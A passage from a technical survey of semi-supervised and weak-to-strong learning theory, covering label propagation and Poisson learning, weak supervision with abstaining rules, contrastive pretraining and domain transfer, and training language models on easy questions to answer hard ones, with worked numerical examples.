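In two or more dimensions, the solution degenerates. Consider a function that has one constant value everywhere except within a distance ε of a labelled point, where it rises steadily to the label. Its slope there is about 1/ε, and the affected volume is proportional to ε^d, so its energy is proportional to

(1/ε²) · ε^d = ε^(d−2).

In three dimensions, halving the width of this spike halves its energy. In two dimensions, the spike must be more gradual, but its energy also approaches zero. The lowest-energy function is therefore almost constant, with a very narrow spike at each label. In terms of the random walk, reaching a labelled point takes so long that the starting point has almost no effect on which one the walk reaches first.

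Nadler and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,000 points from two round clouds on a plane, with two points labelled in each cloud. The values were nearly constant, and dividing them at the natural threshold gave an error rate of 45%, although a better threshold would have separated the classes sensibly. This problem doesn't arise with the crescents if no points lie in the gap between them and every link is shorter than the gap. Each crescent is then a separate graph, and every point in it gets the value of its one label. If stray points connect the crescents, the problem can return.

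Manifold regularization, which Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani introduced in *Manifold Regularization* (2006), learns a function for the whole input space instead of a value for each node. It minimises

loss on the labelled points + γ_A‖f‖² + γ_I E(f).

Here ‖f‖ measures how complex the function is across the whole space, E(f) is the graph energy, and the two γ's weight these penalties. The function can label new inputs without rebuilding the graph. With the usual smooth kernels, which define ‖f‖, ‖f‖ grows without limit as spikes narrow, so the first penalty rules out ever narrower spikes. Nadler and colleagues show that the graph energy is not enough as the only penalty, even when a loss replaces the requirement to match the labels exactly. But a large γ_A, the weight on ‖f‖, favours functions that vary slowly across the plane, which can move the boundary away from the narrow gap between the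 crescents.

Another method fits the labels with a combination of only the few smoothest patterns on the graph, called eigenvectors. It remains stable with unlimited data. Its inventors credited its success to the manifold assumption, but Nadler and colleagues credit the low-density assumption, because these patterns are nearly constant within well-separated clusters.

*Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) found that the spikes still contain useful information. On a graph of 70,000 handwritten digits with one label for each of the ten classes, label propagation classified about 16% of images correctly. The set of ten class values was nearly the same for almost every image, so nearly all images got the same label. Subtracting these shared values before choosing a class raised accuracy to 85.9%.

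Their own method, Poisson learning, builds the correction in. Let yᵢ be the label of point i, written as a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, and let ȳ be the average of the given labels. The values u satisfy

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ) = yᵢ − ȳ at labelled points, and 0 elsewhere,

with the degree-weighted average of u set to zero. In effect, random walks start at the labelled points and carry their labels outward, and subtracting ȳ cancels the part of each walk after it has forgotten its start. *GLL* (2024), which builds graph-based learning into neural networks, describes the change as replacing a squared penalty for missing a label with a term that multiplies values by centred labels.

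| Accuracy | Label propagation, 1 label per class | Poisson learning, 1 label per class | Label propagation, 5 labels per class | Poisson learning, 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16.1% | 90.2% | 69.5% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 18.4% | 60.8% | 57.9% | 72.4% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 14.1% | 53.8% |

All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Poisson learning helped on each, but with one label per class, it was less than half as accurate on objects as on digits. The features used to build the objects graph presumably link many images of different classes, and a better way of spreading labels cannot remove those links. With one label per class, a version that also used the true class sizes reached 96.5% on digits but only 41.8% on objects.

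### Propagating the labels of rules that abstain

So far, the given labels have been correct. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, combine 100 true labels with rules that can be wrong or abstain. They add a penalty of strength μ for departing from the rules' output, and bound the error of the result by counting links from the nearest true label. Points k links away contribute a term based on

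cₖ = (sₖ + μNₖαₖ) / (Cₖ + μNₖ).

Nₖ is the number of these points and αₖ is the rules' average error on them. Cₖ is the total weight of their links to points one step closer to a true label, and sₖ is the total weight of their links to points of the other class. Suppose Nₖ is 10, Cₖ is 20 and sₖ is 2. Without the rules, cₖ is 0.10. With μ = 2, it rises to 0.15 if αₖ is 20% and falls to 0.075 if αₖ is 5%. The full bound adds up terms for each step away from the true labels, so it weakens with distance. It can grow quickly if more links lead away from the labels than towards them.

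The table shows results for the training data in two spam-detection tasks. Pukdee and colleagues report overall accuracy, counting every abstention as half right. The accuracies on covered inputs follow from those scores.

| Method | YouTube comments: coverage | YouTube comments: accuracy on covered inputs | Text messages: coverage | Text messages: accuracy on covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
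| Rules combined with Snorkel | 89.8% | 79% | 48.3% | 92% |
| Propagation from true labels only | 12.0% | about 100% | 9.4% | about 100% |
| Propagation with rules weighted by estimated reliability | 89.8% | 94% | 49.0% | 93% |
| Liger | 100.0% | 81% | 96.0% | 80% |

On the comments, adding the graph and the reliability estimates corrected many pseudolabels but produced almost no new ones. The graph links only very similar inputs, so it can break into many pieces, and labels cannot spread between them. Liger, which copies a rule's label to inputs within a chosen radius, labeled nearly every input. Its labels on the text messages were less accurate, but its overall score was still higher (78.6% compared with 71.0%) because even an unreliable label can be better than a random guess.

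Pukdee and colleagues then trained a separate student on each set of labels. On the comments, the labels that were 94% accurate produced a student with 87.8% test accuracy. Labels from another version of their method were only about 88% accurate at the same coverage, but the student trained on them reached 90.3%. Label accuracy alone therefore did not determine which student was better.

On the text messages, the student trained on the rules' combined labels scored 96.2% on the test set, although those labels covered only about half of the training messages. Labeling the covered half correctly and guessing at random on the rest would give about 74%. The student therefore spread correct labels much further than the graph did, unless nearly all the uncovered messages belonged to one class.

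### What the student adds to the shape of the data

The cluster, low-density and manifold assumptions concern only the inputs and their true labels, and a student can fail even when all three hold perfectly. No straight line separates the two crescents, so a linear classifier on the points' coordinates must make mistakes however clearly the unlabelled points outline the gap. Label propagation avoids this problem because it assigns labels directly on the graph. For a separately trained student, Lang and colleagues' argument requires both expansion in the data and robustness in the student, defined over the same neighbours.

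A connected cluster can still expand poorly. Suppose a crescent has 1,000 evenly spaced points, each linked only to the ones beside it. The 500 points nearest one tip have only one neighbour outside the set, so adding it gives 501 points, an expansion factor of 1.002. A student could switch labels halfway along the crescent, and only one of the 999 links would join points with different labels.

If each point is linked to the nearest 100 on either side, the same set expands by a factor of 1.2, and the switch breaks about 5% of the links. These longer links are still shorter than the gap between the crescents. Links longer than half a radius could join points of different classes, and a student that treated those neighbours alike would spread labels to the wrong crescent.

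## Photographs and sketches linked by pretraining

Label propagation spreads labels along a graph of similar inputs. Before any labels exist, contrastive pretraining turns such a graph into features for a student. It trains a network on unlabelled images to give two altered copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

Suppose a network has learned in this way from photographs and sketches of clocks and butterflies. A supervisor then labels the photographs and abstains on the sketches, so the photographs form S and the sketches form T. The student is a linear classifier trained only on the network's features for the photographs. The theory took SentenceBERT's features as given in the film experiment, but here it also describes how pretraining produces the features, and therefore which uncovered images resemble which covered ones.

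### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe the data with an augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the altered images that could occur, and the link between x and x′ has the weight

w(x, x′) = E[A(x | z) · A(x′ | z)].

Here z is a random original image, and A(x | z) is the probability that altering z produces x. The weight is therefore the probability that two random alterations of the same random original produce x and x′. Typical alterations are cropping, blurring and recolouring. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog are barely linked. Two very different bulldogs may still be connected through a chain of intermediate bulldogs.

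The graph covers the whole population of images, including those outside the training set. Two originals in a training set almost never produce the same altered image, so a graph of the training set alone would connect almost none of them. The theory relies on the network to generalise from the training set to the population.

### A loss that factorizes the graph

Let f(x) be the list of k features that the network gives to x. The spectral contrastive loss is

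L(f) = −2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are altered copies of the same original and x⁻ is a copy of an independently chosen one. The first term rewards similar features for copies of the same image. The second penalises overlap between the features of unrelated images.

Minimising this loss amounts to factorizing a matrix. Let w(x) be the total weight of the links at x, and let Ā be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)). If we approximate each entry by the product of √w(x) f(x) and √w(x′) f(x′), the total squared error is

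constant − 2 Σ w(x, x′) f(x) · f(x′) + Σ w(x)w(x′)(f(x) · f(x′))².

The two sums equal the loss because w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as copies of one original, and w(x)w(x′) is the probability of drawing them independently. The features that minimize the loss therefore give the best approximation to Ā possible with k numbers per image. By a standard theorem, these features are the k eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues, up to rescaling and rotation that do not affect what a linear classifier can do.

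Each eigenvector assigns a number to every image, and its eigenvalue is large if linked images get similar numbers. If the graph consists of m separate pieces, the largest possible eigenvalue, 1, occurs m times. After rescaling, the corresponding eigenvectors are constant within each piece, so a linear classifier can give each piece any label. A few links between the pieces lower some of these eigenvalues slightly.

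### How well a linear classifier can do

HaoChen and colleagues assume that some classifier can recover an image's class from an altered copy with an error rate of at most α. With two classes, let g be 1 for images of one class and 0 for the other. If α is small, links rarely join the classes, so g rarely changes across a link and must be close to a linear combination of the first k eigenvectors. If λ is 1 minus the next eigenvalue, some linear combination of the features predicts g with a mean squared error of at most α/λ.

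With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the mean squared error is at most 0.01. If the classifier thresholds its output at ½, each mislabeled image has a squared error of at least ¼, so at most 4% of the altered images are mislabeled.

The general theorem replaces λ with a measure of how hard the graph is to divide. For any division into k/2 parts (rounded down), find the part with the largest share of its link weight leading out of it. Let ρ be the smallest value of this share over all such divisions. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

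error ≤ α/ρ².

The theorem requires at least twice as many features as classes, and a network that can represent a minimiser of the loss. If each dog breed forms its own cluster, there must also be more than twice as many features as breeds, or ρ may be close to zero.

This bound applies to the best linear classifier for the whole population. A student given labels only for photographs may fit those labels perfectly with a different classifier.

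### Four groups of images

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to a four-node graph. In its example the sketches have labels and the photographs do not, but the calculation is the same with the roles reversed. Suppose the link weights are as follows.

| | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock photo | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
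| Butterfly photo | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Clock sketch | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Butterfly sketch | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Dividing the weights by 72 turns them into probabilities. These would arise if altering an image left it in its own group about 72% of the time, changed only its class 15% of the time, only its domain (photograph or sketch) 11%, and both 1.5%. For example, a tight crop can make a clock look like part of a butterfly, and removing the colour can make a photograph look like a sketch.

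The matrix has four eigenvectors, each a pattern of plus and minus signs. We get each eigenvalue by applying the eigenvector's signs to the weights in the first row and adding them up. The last column gives the eigenvalues after we swap the 3s and the 1s.

| Pattern | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Eigenvalue | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 18 | 18 |
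| Domain | + | + | − | − | 10 | 10 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 8 | 4 |
| Class times domain | + | − | − | + | 4 | 8 |

A network with three features keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In the original graph, these are the constant, domain and class patterns. After rescaling, a clock photograph has the features (1, 0.75, 0.67), a butterfly photograph (1, 0.75, −0.67), a clock sketch (1, −0.75, 0.67) and a butterfly sketch (1, −0.75, −0.67). The photographs differ only in the third feature, so a student that separates them with the widest possible margin uses only that feature and labels every sketch correctly.

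The swap links clock photographs more strongly to butterfly sketches than to clock sketches, as might happen if clock photographs and butterfly sketches usually had the same background. The third feature is now class times domain instead of class. This feature still separates the photographs perfectly, but its sign is reversed for the sketches. The student therefore labels every sketch wrongly, and this can't be detected from its performance on photographs.

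Adding a fourth feature would not fix this. The student would then use both class and class times domain, and its score for "clock" on a clock sketch would be proportional to the eigenvalue of class minus the eigenvalue of class times domain. This difference is positive in the original graph (8 − 4) but negative after the swap (4 − 8). With only two features, the network would keep constant and domain, and the student could not tell the classes apart, even in photographs.

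The student's training method matters too. A student could give weight to the domain feature without changing its labels for photographs, and enough weight would make it label every sketch a clock. Choosing the widest margin rules this out because the domain feature does not help separate the photographs.

### Conditions for labels to reach the sketches

Shen and colleagues require links within a group to be the most common, and links that change both class and domain to be rarer than links that change only one. They prove that a network with r + 1 features then transfers labels in a larger random graph with r classes, two domains and n images in each group. The student's error on the unlabelled domain shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The bound weakens as links that change both class and domain become nearly as common as the others. The proof assumes that links form independently and with the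 same probabilities throughout each group, which Shen and colleagues call a highly stylized setting.

*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compares only the links between domains, which must be stronger for images of the same class than for images of different classes. Links between clocks and butterflies within a domain can be rare. If we lower the weight of those links in the four-node graph from 4 to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 14.5 for the constant feature, 11.5 for class, 7.5 for class times domain and 6.5 for domain. The three features with the largest eigenvalues now omit domain, but the score for a clock sketch is proportional to 11.5 − 7.5, which is positive, so the student still labels it correctly.

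Their theorem also covers irregular graphs, with stricter requirements. Each group must have few links to other groups, and every sketch must have several times as much link weight to photographs of its own class as to those of any other class. A factor of 8 is enough for the proof. The four-node graph has a factor of only 3, so transfer can occur well outside the range the theorem covers.

The theorem applies to a particular student. It averages the features of the labelled photographs in each class, giving a vector bᵢ for class i, and assigns an image x to the class with the largest value of

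f(x) · Σᵗ⁻¹bᵢ.

Here Σ is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all images, with or without labels, and t is a whole number. Roughly, the student compares the chances that a random walk of t steps from the sketch ends at a photograph of each class. In the four-node graph, a walk from a clock sketch has these chances:

| Steps | Ends at a clock photo | Ends at a butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
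| 2 | 21.0% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 23.3% |

Longer walks reduce the influence of patterns that the k features omit, which helps in large graphs with many such patterns. But as a walk gets longer, its position depends less on where it started, so the theorem sets an upper limit on t.

This condition is weaker than the one in Cai and colleagues' theorem on label propagation between paired subgroups. According to HaoChen and colleagues, that theorem requires the links between clock photographs and clock sketches to outweigh those between clock photographs and butterfly photographs. In the four-node graph, the first links have weight 3 and the second have weight 4, so the theorem's condition fails. The graph also supports transfer in the other direction, so a student that learned to tell photographs from sketches using only clocks would also succeed on butterflies.

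### Experiments with real images

Shen and colleagues pretrained networks on images from both domains, then trained them further on labels from one domain. DomainNet contains 40 classes in four domains, including photographs and sketches. Living-17, like the earlier Entity-30 task, tests transfer to new subcategories. The table gives accuracy on the unlabelled domain. The third column shows the better result from DANN (the feature-matching method that Cai and colleagues tested) and SENTRY (a form of self-training). For each baseline, the table gives the result with the better of two sets of alterations.

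| Benchmark | Labelled images only | DANN or SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining | Pretraining with further domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (average of 12 pairs) | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 58.9% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% | – |

Pretraining roughly matched the better baseline on two benchmarks and exceeded it on the other two. On the last benchmark, it also matched the 75.3% previously reported for Dirt-T, a specialised method. The results in the last column use extra unlabelled data, so the comparison there is not like-for-like.

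On DomainNet, a classifier could identify an image's domain from the pretrained features with an error rate of about 8%, compared with 14% for DANN's features. The directions that separated domains were almost at right angles to those that separated classes, as in the four-node graph. A student can therefore do well on T even when its features distinguish S from T.

To estimate the link weights, they trained classifiers to tell which of two groups, such as clock photographs and butterfly sketches, an altered image came from. A high error rate suggests that the two groups have many similar altered images.

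| The two groups share | Living-17 | DomainNet | DomainNet, starting from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 36.6% | 27.4% | 4.6% |
| Domain only | 21.4% | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Neither | 19.6% | 25.1% | 0.5% |

Groups that shared neither were always the easiest to tell apart, as the theory requires. The classifiers trained from scratch had little data, so their error rates may exaggerate the overlap. Starting from CLIP gave much lower error rates and a clearer order. But both sets of rates come from trained networks, so they depend on which images a network represents similarly as well as on how often alterations coincide.

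The ratios of these error rates also explained much of the variation in accuracy across the 12 DomainNet pairs (R² = 0.78), after adjusting for the difficulty of each target domain. The ratio of "class only" to "neither" mattered most. The same formula fitted the baselines poorly (average R² = 0.21). The fit has two free parameters and only 12 data points, and estimating the ratios requires class labels in both domains.

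Shen and colleagues also changed the links directly by pretraining on only those Living-17 images whose domain a classifier could identify most confidently, which removed the images most likely to bridge the two domains. Accuracy on the unlabelled domain fell by 4 to 16 points compared with pretraining on random subsets of the same size. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation was that bridging images help labels to spread.

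HaoChen and colleagues tested their averaging student on two of the same benchmarks, using features from the spectral contrastive loss. On the unlabelled parts of Living-17 and Entity-30, an ordinary linear classifier scored 54.7% and 46.4%. The averaging student scored 67.4% and 62.3% with t = 1, and 72.0% and 65.1% with t = 2. With t = 1, however, it was less accurate than the ordinary classifier on the labelled subcategories, so choosing between the two by accuracy on S would have selected the worse one for T.

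### Do altered images overlap at all?

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) question whether the augmentation graph has enough links to explain this. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images an altered copy came from. On new copies of the same images, the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. If copies of different images almost never coincide, the graph breaks into one small piece per image.

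The loss then rewards a network for keeping copies of the same image together and different images apart, but not for placing two clocks near each other. We could swap the features of a clock and a butterfly without changing the loss. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if different images never share a copy and there are far more images than features, any network's features can be rearranged among the images so that the loss is no higher but a linear classifier performs close to guessing. A bound that depends only on the alterations and the value of the loss cannot rule out this rearrangement.

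A small overlap does not help much. If a network can identify the original 99.5% of the time, λ in the error bound is at most about 0.01 when there are far more images than features. With α = 0.001 as before, the bound on wrong labels rises from 4% to 40%.

One example of the problem uses inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The label depends on the first few coordinates. An alteration leaves those unchanged and shrinks the others by a random factor. Shrinking a coordinate does not change its sign, so the original can be recovered from any altered copy.

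| Features | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal features, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Misleading features, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Learned by a two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Learned by the same network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Learned by a linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the learned features, the linear model's had the highest loss but the best accuracy. A linear feature that gives weight to a shrunken coordinate changes from copy to copy, so training pushes that weight towards zero. A flexible network can compute the signs of the shrunken coordinates, which are the same in every copy but unrelated to the label.

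Saunshi and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a few extra pixels that encoded its identity and survived every alteration. Two architectures, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, reached a very low loss by using these pixels, but their features were almost useless for classification. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, did not use the pixels and still learned good features. With the usual alterations and no added pixels, all three architectures performed similarly.

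The identification test does not prove that the population graph lacks links. It used 5,000 images per class, while the graph includes every image that could occur, many of them nearly identical, so identifying the original there would be harder. But the experiment with added pixels shows that contrastive learning can succeed even when links between images are absent by design, so the links cannot be the only explanation.

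### Clusters that the architecture can separate

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, respond by adding the network's architecture to the theory. A division of the graph then matters only if the network can represent it, which means the network can output exactly 1 on one cluster and exactly 0 on all other data.

For a function g and a cluster C, they compare how much g varies between copies of the same original with how much it varies across the whole cluster:

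Q(g) = E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] / E[(g(x) − g(x′))²],

where x′ is an independent draw from C. If C consists of two unconnected halves, a function that is 0 on one half and 1 on the other has a Q of zero. But if no function available to the network can do this, Q can stay above some positive value β, and the two halves count as one cluster. When copies of the same original fall into different clusters with a probability of at most α, and the m clusters are equally common, m features allow a linear classifier to predict the labels with a squared error of at most

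(α/β) / (1 − mα).

With ten clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.01.

A more general version of the theorem explains the example with coordinates of 1 and −1. Suppose there are 20 coordinates, alterations leave five of them unchanged, and the label is the sign of one of those five. A linear network needs only five features to guarantee a perfect classifier. An unrestricted network can minimise the loss and still fail with as many as 524,288 (2¹⁹) features. If the label can be any function of the five coordinates, a single layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, succeeds with 32 features, while an unrestricted network can minimise the loss and still fail with up to 32,768.

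The number of features has to match the number of divisions the network can represent. Extra features may capture the wrong patterns and leave out the right ones, whereas in the 2021 theory having more features did no harm.

If the network could not represent the division between photographs and sketches of clocks, the two groups could now belong to one cluster without sharing any altered copies. On DomainNet, however, a classifier identified the domain from the pretrained features with only 8% error, so the network evidently could represent much of that division. Transfer on DomainNet must therefore depend on how the groups are arranged, which HaoChen and Ma's theorem does not address.

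Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, examine the same trade-off when the goal is to recover the hidden factors behind the data. They represent these factors as a point on a sphere and assume that different points produce different observations. If alterations can change every factor, with small changes more likely than large ones, minimising a standard contrastive loss recovers all distances between points. If alterations hold some factors fixed, an arrangement that distorts these distances has a lower loss than any that preserves them.

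In simulations, a general-purpose network recovered three coordinates almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99) when alterations changed all three. With one coordinate fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating the data, and to 0.72 for the fifth. Networks designed to invert the generating process still reached at least 0.88 in the four cases where such a network was available. Their design already included much of the solution, so these results are closer to a best case than to what a realistic design would achieve. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 outperformed a vision transformer, which outperformed a plain network, and the gaps widened when Zaliaduonis and colleagues removed cropping from the alterations.

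The two theories require different alterations because they serve different goals. Recovering every distance requires alterations that can change any factor, including the class, while the 2021 error bound requires alterations that almost never change the class. A linear classifier does not need every distance, so the distortion used in the proof, which shrinks the factors that vary, may do little harm if the label depends on the fixed ones.

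### What pretraining gives a student of a weak supervisor

Two theories from 2026 address what pretraining contributes when a weak supervisor provides the labels. In both, the supervisor labels every training input, so they concern pseudolabel correction rather than coverage expansion.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the true label of an input x is f(v* · x), where v* is a direction in d-dimensional space and f is a known function without a simple linear or quadratic trend. The supervisor uses the same f with a direction that is only partly right. The inputs follow a normal distribution stretched along one direction, which pretraining finds. This direction must be close enough to v*, so the most prominent pattern in the unlabelled data has to be relevant to the task.

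A student that starts from a random direction has a correlation with v* of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d, the student makes almost no progress, even with true labels. Pretraining can instead start it in a region around v* where, for a student with direction w,

(average gradient) · (w − v*) ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖.

Here μ measures the pull towards the truth, and φ is an upper limit on the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. When the student is further than φ/μ from v*, the right side is positive and training moves the student closer on average. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, that distance is 0.2, or about 11 degrees. For three example functions, the proof's guarantee extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v*, but simulations worked from starting points up to about 50 degrees away.

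The inequality alone does not guarantee that the student will outperform its supervisor. If w equals the supervisor's direction, the student fits every pseudolabel and the gradient is zero. A supervisor inside the region must therefore already be within φ/μ of the truth, which is the tightest bound the inequality can give for the student.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early in pretraining, students did not outperform their supervisors. They gained this ability later, in what the researchers call a phase transition, and it correlated with how clearly the models represented concepts as directions in their internal activations. The researchers acknowledge other theoretical work in which students surpass their supervisors without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization.

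*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that pretraining provides less specific knowledge. The quality of an answer is a sum of scores for different tasks, each depending on one direction in the space of inputs. For each task, pretraining has identified a small subspace that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor specialises in one task and has nearly learned its direction. The student generates its own training inputs, almost all inside the subspace for that task, and the supervisor scores them.

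The number of scored inputs the student needs then grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, regardless of the dimension of the full space. If s is 100 and the full space has 10,000 dimensions, s^(3/2) is 1,000. The corresponding figure for training the supervisor is 10 billion for a task whose simplest component is of fourth degree. Both figures omit constant and logarithmic factors.

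The supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student is guaranteed to learn the direction. The student's advantage is that it also keeps what it has learned about other tasks, provided enough of the network's units are devoted to them. Awano and Suzuki prove that ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from the full space can erase features whose directions resemble the target's, even when the scores for the target task are correct. If the supervisor abstained on some inputs in the subspace, a student that had found the right direction could still score them, but only under the model's assumption that the same direction determines the score everywhere.

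## Language models trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

S and T differed in style in the example of photographs and sketches, but they can also differ in difficulty. People can label school science questions reliably, but even specialists often get advanced physics questions wrong. If we train a language model only on the easy questions, they form S and the hard questions form T. The model can succeed on T only if the easy and hard questions share something that the model can learn in training.

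### Inputs that contain an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a simple account of that common element. They assume that an input can contain an easy pattern, which both the weak supervisor and the student can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Easy-only points contain just the easy pattern, hard-only points just the hard one, and overlap points both.

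In the spam example, the easy pattern is the phrase "check out" and the hard pattern is self-promotion. "Check out my channel" has both patterns, so it is an overlap point. The student can learn from its label how to label "Subscribe to my page", which is a hard-only point.

The student learns almost nothing from the hard-only points, even if the supervisor labels them. If the supervisor labels 100 of them by guessing, about 50 labels support the right reading of the hard pattern and 50 support the wrong one. Adding 40 overlap points with 95% accurate labels gives the student 38 more examples that support the right reading and 2 that support the wrong one. The amount of useful data for learning the hard pattern is therefore the number of overlap points, however large the training set is.

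The account also assumes that training makes the student use the hard pattern. The supervisor's labels depend only on the easy pattern, so a student could fit all of them without using the hard one, as the word-count student did with the film reviews.

### Error bounds for hard-only points

Shin and colleagues build on the expansion argument of Lang and colleagues. Their main theorem covers hard-only points that have a pseudolabel, so it describes pseudolabel correction. For one class, let ε₂ be the supervisor's error rate on these points and d the share of these points on which the student and supervisor disagree. Let e be the share of correctly labelled overlap points on which the student and supervisor disagree, and n the share of those overlap points on which the student is not robust. The expansion constant c links correctly labelled overlap points to wrongly labelled hard-only points.

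The student is both right and robust on at least 1 − e − n of the correctly labelled overlap points. By expansion and robustness, it is then right on at least c(1 − e − n) of the mislabelled hard-only points. Each of these corrections is a disagreement with the supervisor, which leaves less of d for new mistakes. Adding the largest possible share of new mistakes to the largest possible share of uncorrected ones gives

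error on covered hard-only points ≤ d + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − e − n).

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of hard-only points, the student disagrees with it on 40%, e is 0.05 and n is 0. If c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 11.6%. If c is 0.5, the bound is 42%, which is higher than the supervisor's error rate and so doesn't guarantee any improvement.

An appendix covers hard-only points on which the supervisor abstains. The result has the same form as the one-sided bound for the film reviews, but only disagreement on overlap points counts:

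error on uncovered hard-only points ≤ n + max(q, d / (c(1 − ε₁))).

ε₁ is the supervisor's error rate on overlap points, d is the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor on those points, and n is the share of uncovered hard-only points on which the student is not robust. The constant c is now defined from the uncovered hard-only points to the correctly labelled overlap points. If d and ε₁ are both 0.05, and n and q are zero, the bound is 6.6% when c is 0.8 and 53% when c is 0.1.

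Overlap density, the share of overlap points in the data, matters even though it does not appear in either formula, because training limits only the student's overall rate of disagreement with the labels. If the student disagrees with 2% of all labels and 40% of the covered inputs are overlap points, it can disagree on at most 5% of the overlap points. If only 2% are overlap points, it could disagree on all of them.

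### Testing the effect of overlap density

Shin and colleagues first used artificial data, in which they knew the type of every point. The supervisor and the student were both logistic regressions, but the supervisor was not given the hard features. The training data had 100 easy-only points, 100 hard-only points and a number of overlap points that they increased in steps of five. As they added overlap points, most of the student's gain in accuracy came from the hard-only points, where the supervisor's labels were no better than chance. On easy-only points, the student was at first less accurate than the supervisor because of the noisy labels, but it gradually caught up. On overlap points, it was also less accurate at first but eventually became more accurate than the supervisor.

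These types are not marked in real datasets, so Shin and colleagues estimate them. They classify an input as hard-only if the supervisor has low confidence on it. If the features of a remaining input closely resemble those of a hard-only input, they treat it as an overlap point. They set the thresholds for confidence and resemblance with an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the sorted scores. This procedure does not require true labels, whereas calculating the expansion constants for the film reviews did.

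They applied the method to 19 language datasets, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervised a linear classifier on the features of an 8-billion-parameter model. They also used nine weak-supervision datasets, where rules combined by Snorkel supervised a small neural network. In each case they varied the share of detected overlap points in the training data from 0% to 100%.

Students' accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points, but by how much varied between datasets. When overlap points were scarce or detection was too noisy, students did worse than their supervisors. In a middle range, they matched their supervisors or did slightly better. When overlap points were plentiful and detected well, they came close to students trained on true labels.

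These results fit the proposed mechanism, but cleaner labels could explain part of the gain. Raising the share of overlap points also removes inputs that the supervisor labeled with low confidence, and those labels are probably wrong more often.

Shin and colleagues also used the estimates to decide where to collect data. Their method repeatedly samples from the source with the highest score, which is its estimated overlap density plus a bonus if it has rarely been sampled. When one source had 90% detected overlap and another had 10%, the method produced better students than random sampling on some datasets, including one of product reviews. They do not expect it to work where overlap points are rare or hard to detect.

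### School questions as training data for college questions

Early experiments with large language models suggested that difficulty was barely an obstacle. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones. They compared the result with the same model without training and with a model trained on hard questions:

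gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If the untrained model scores 50%, and training on easy questions raises that to 58% while training on hard questions raises it to 60%, then easy training has recovered 80% of the gap.

They used four sets of questions covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. Six measures of difficulty reflected human judgement or the form of the question: school grade, expert rating, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. In the main experiments, they put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of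 the gap on each of the first six measures.

Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy data could still be the better choice if hard data had more labelling errors. In one test, models trained on easy questions with 10% wrong labels did better on college questions than models trained on hard questions with 20% wrong labels.

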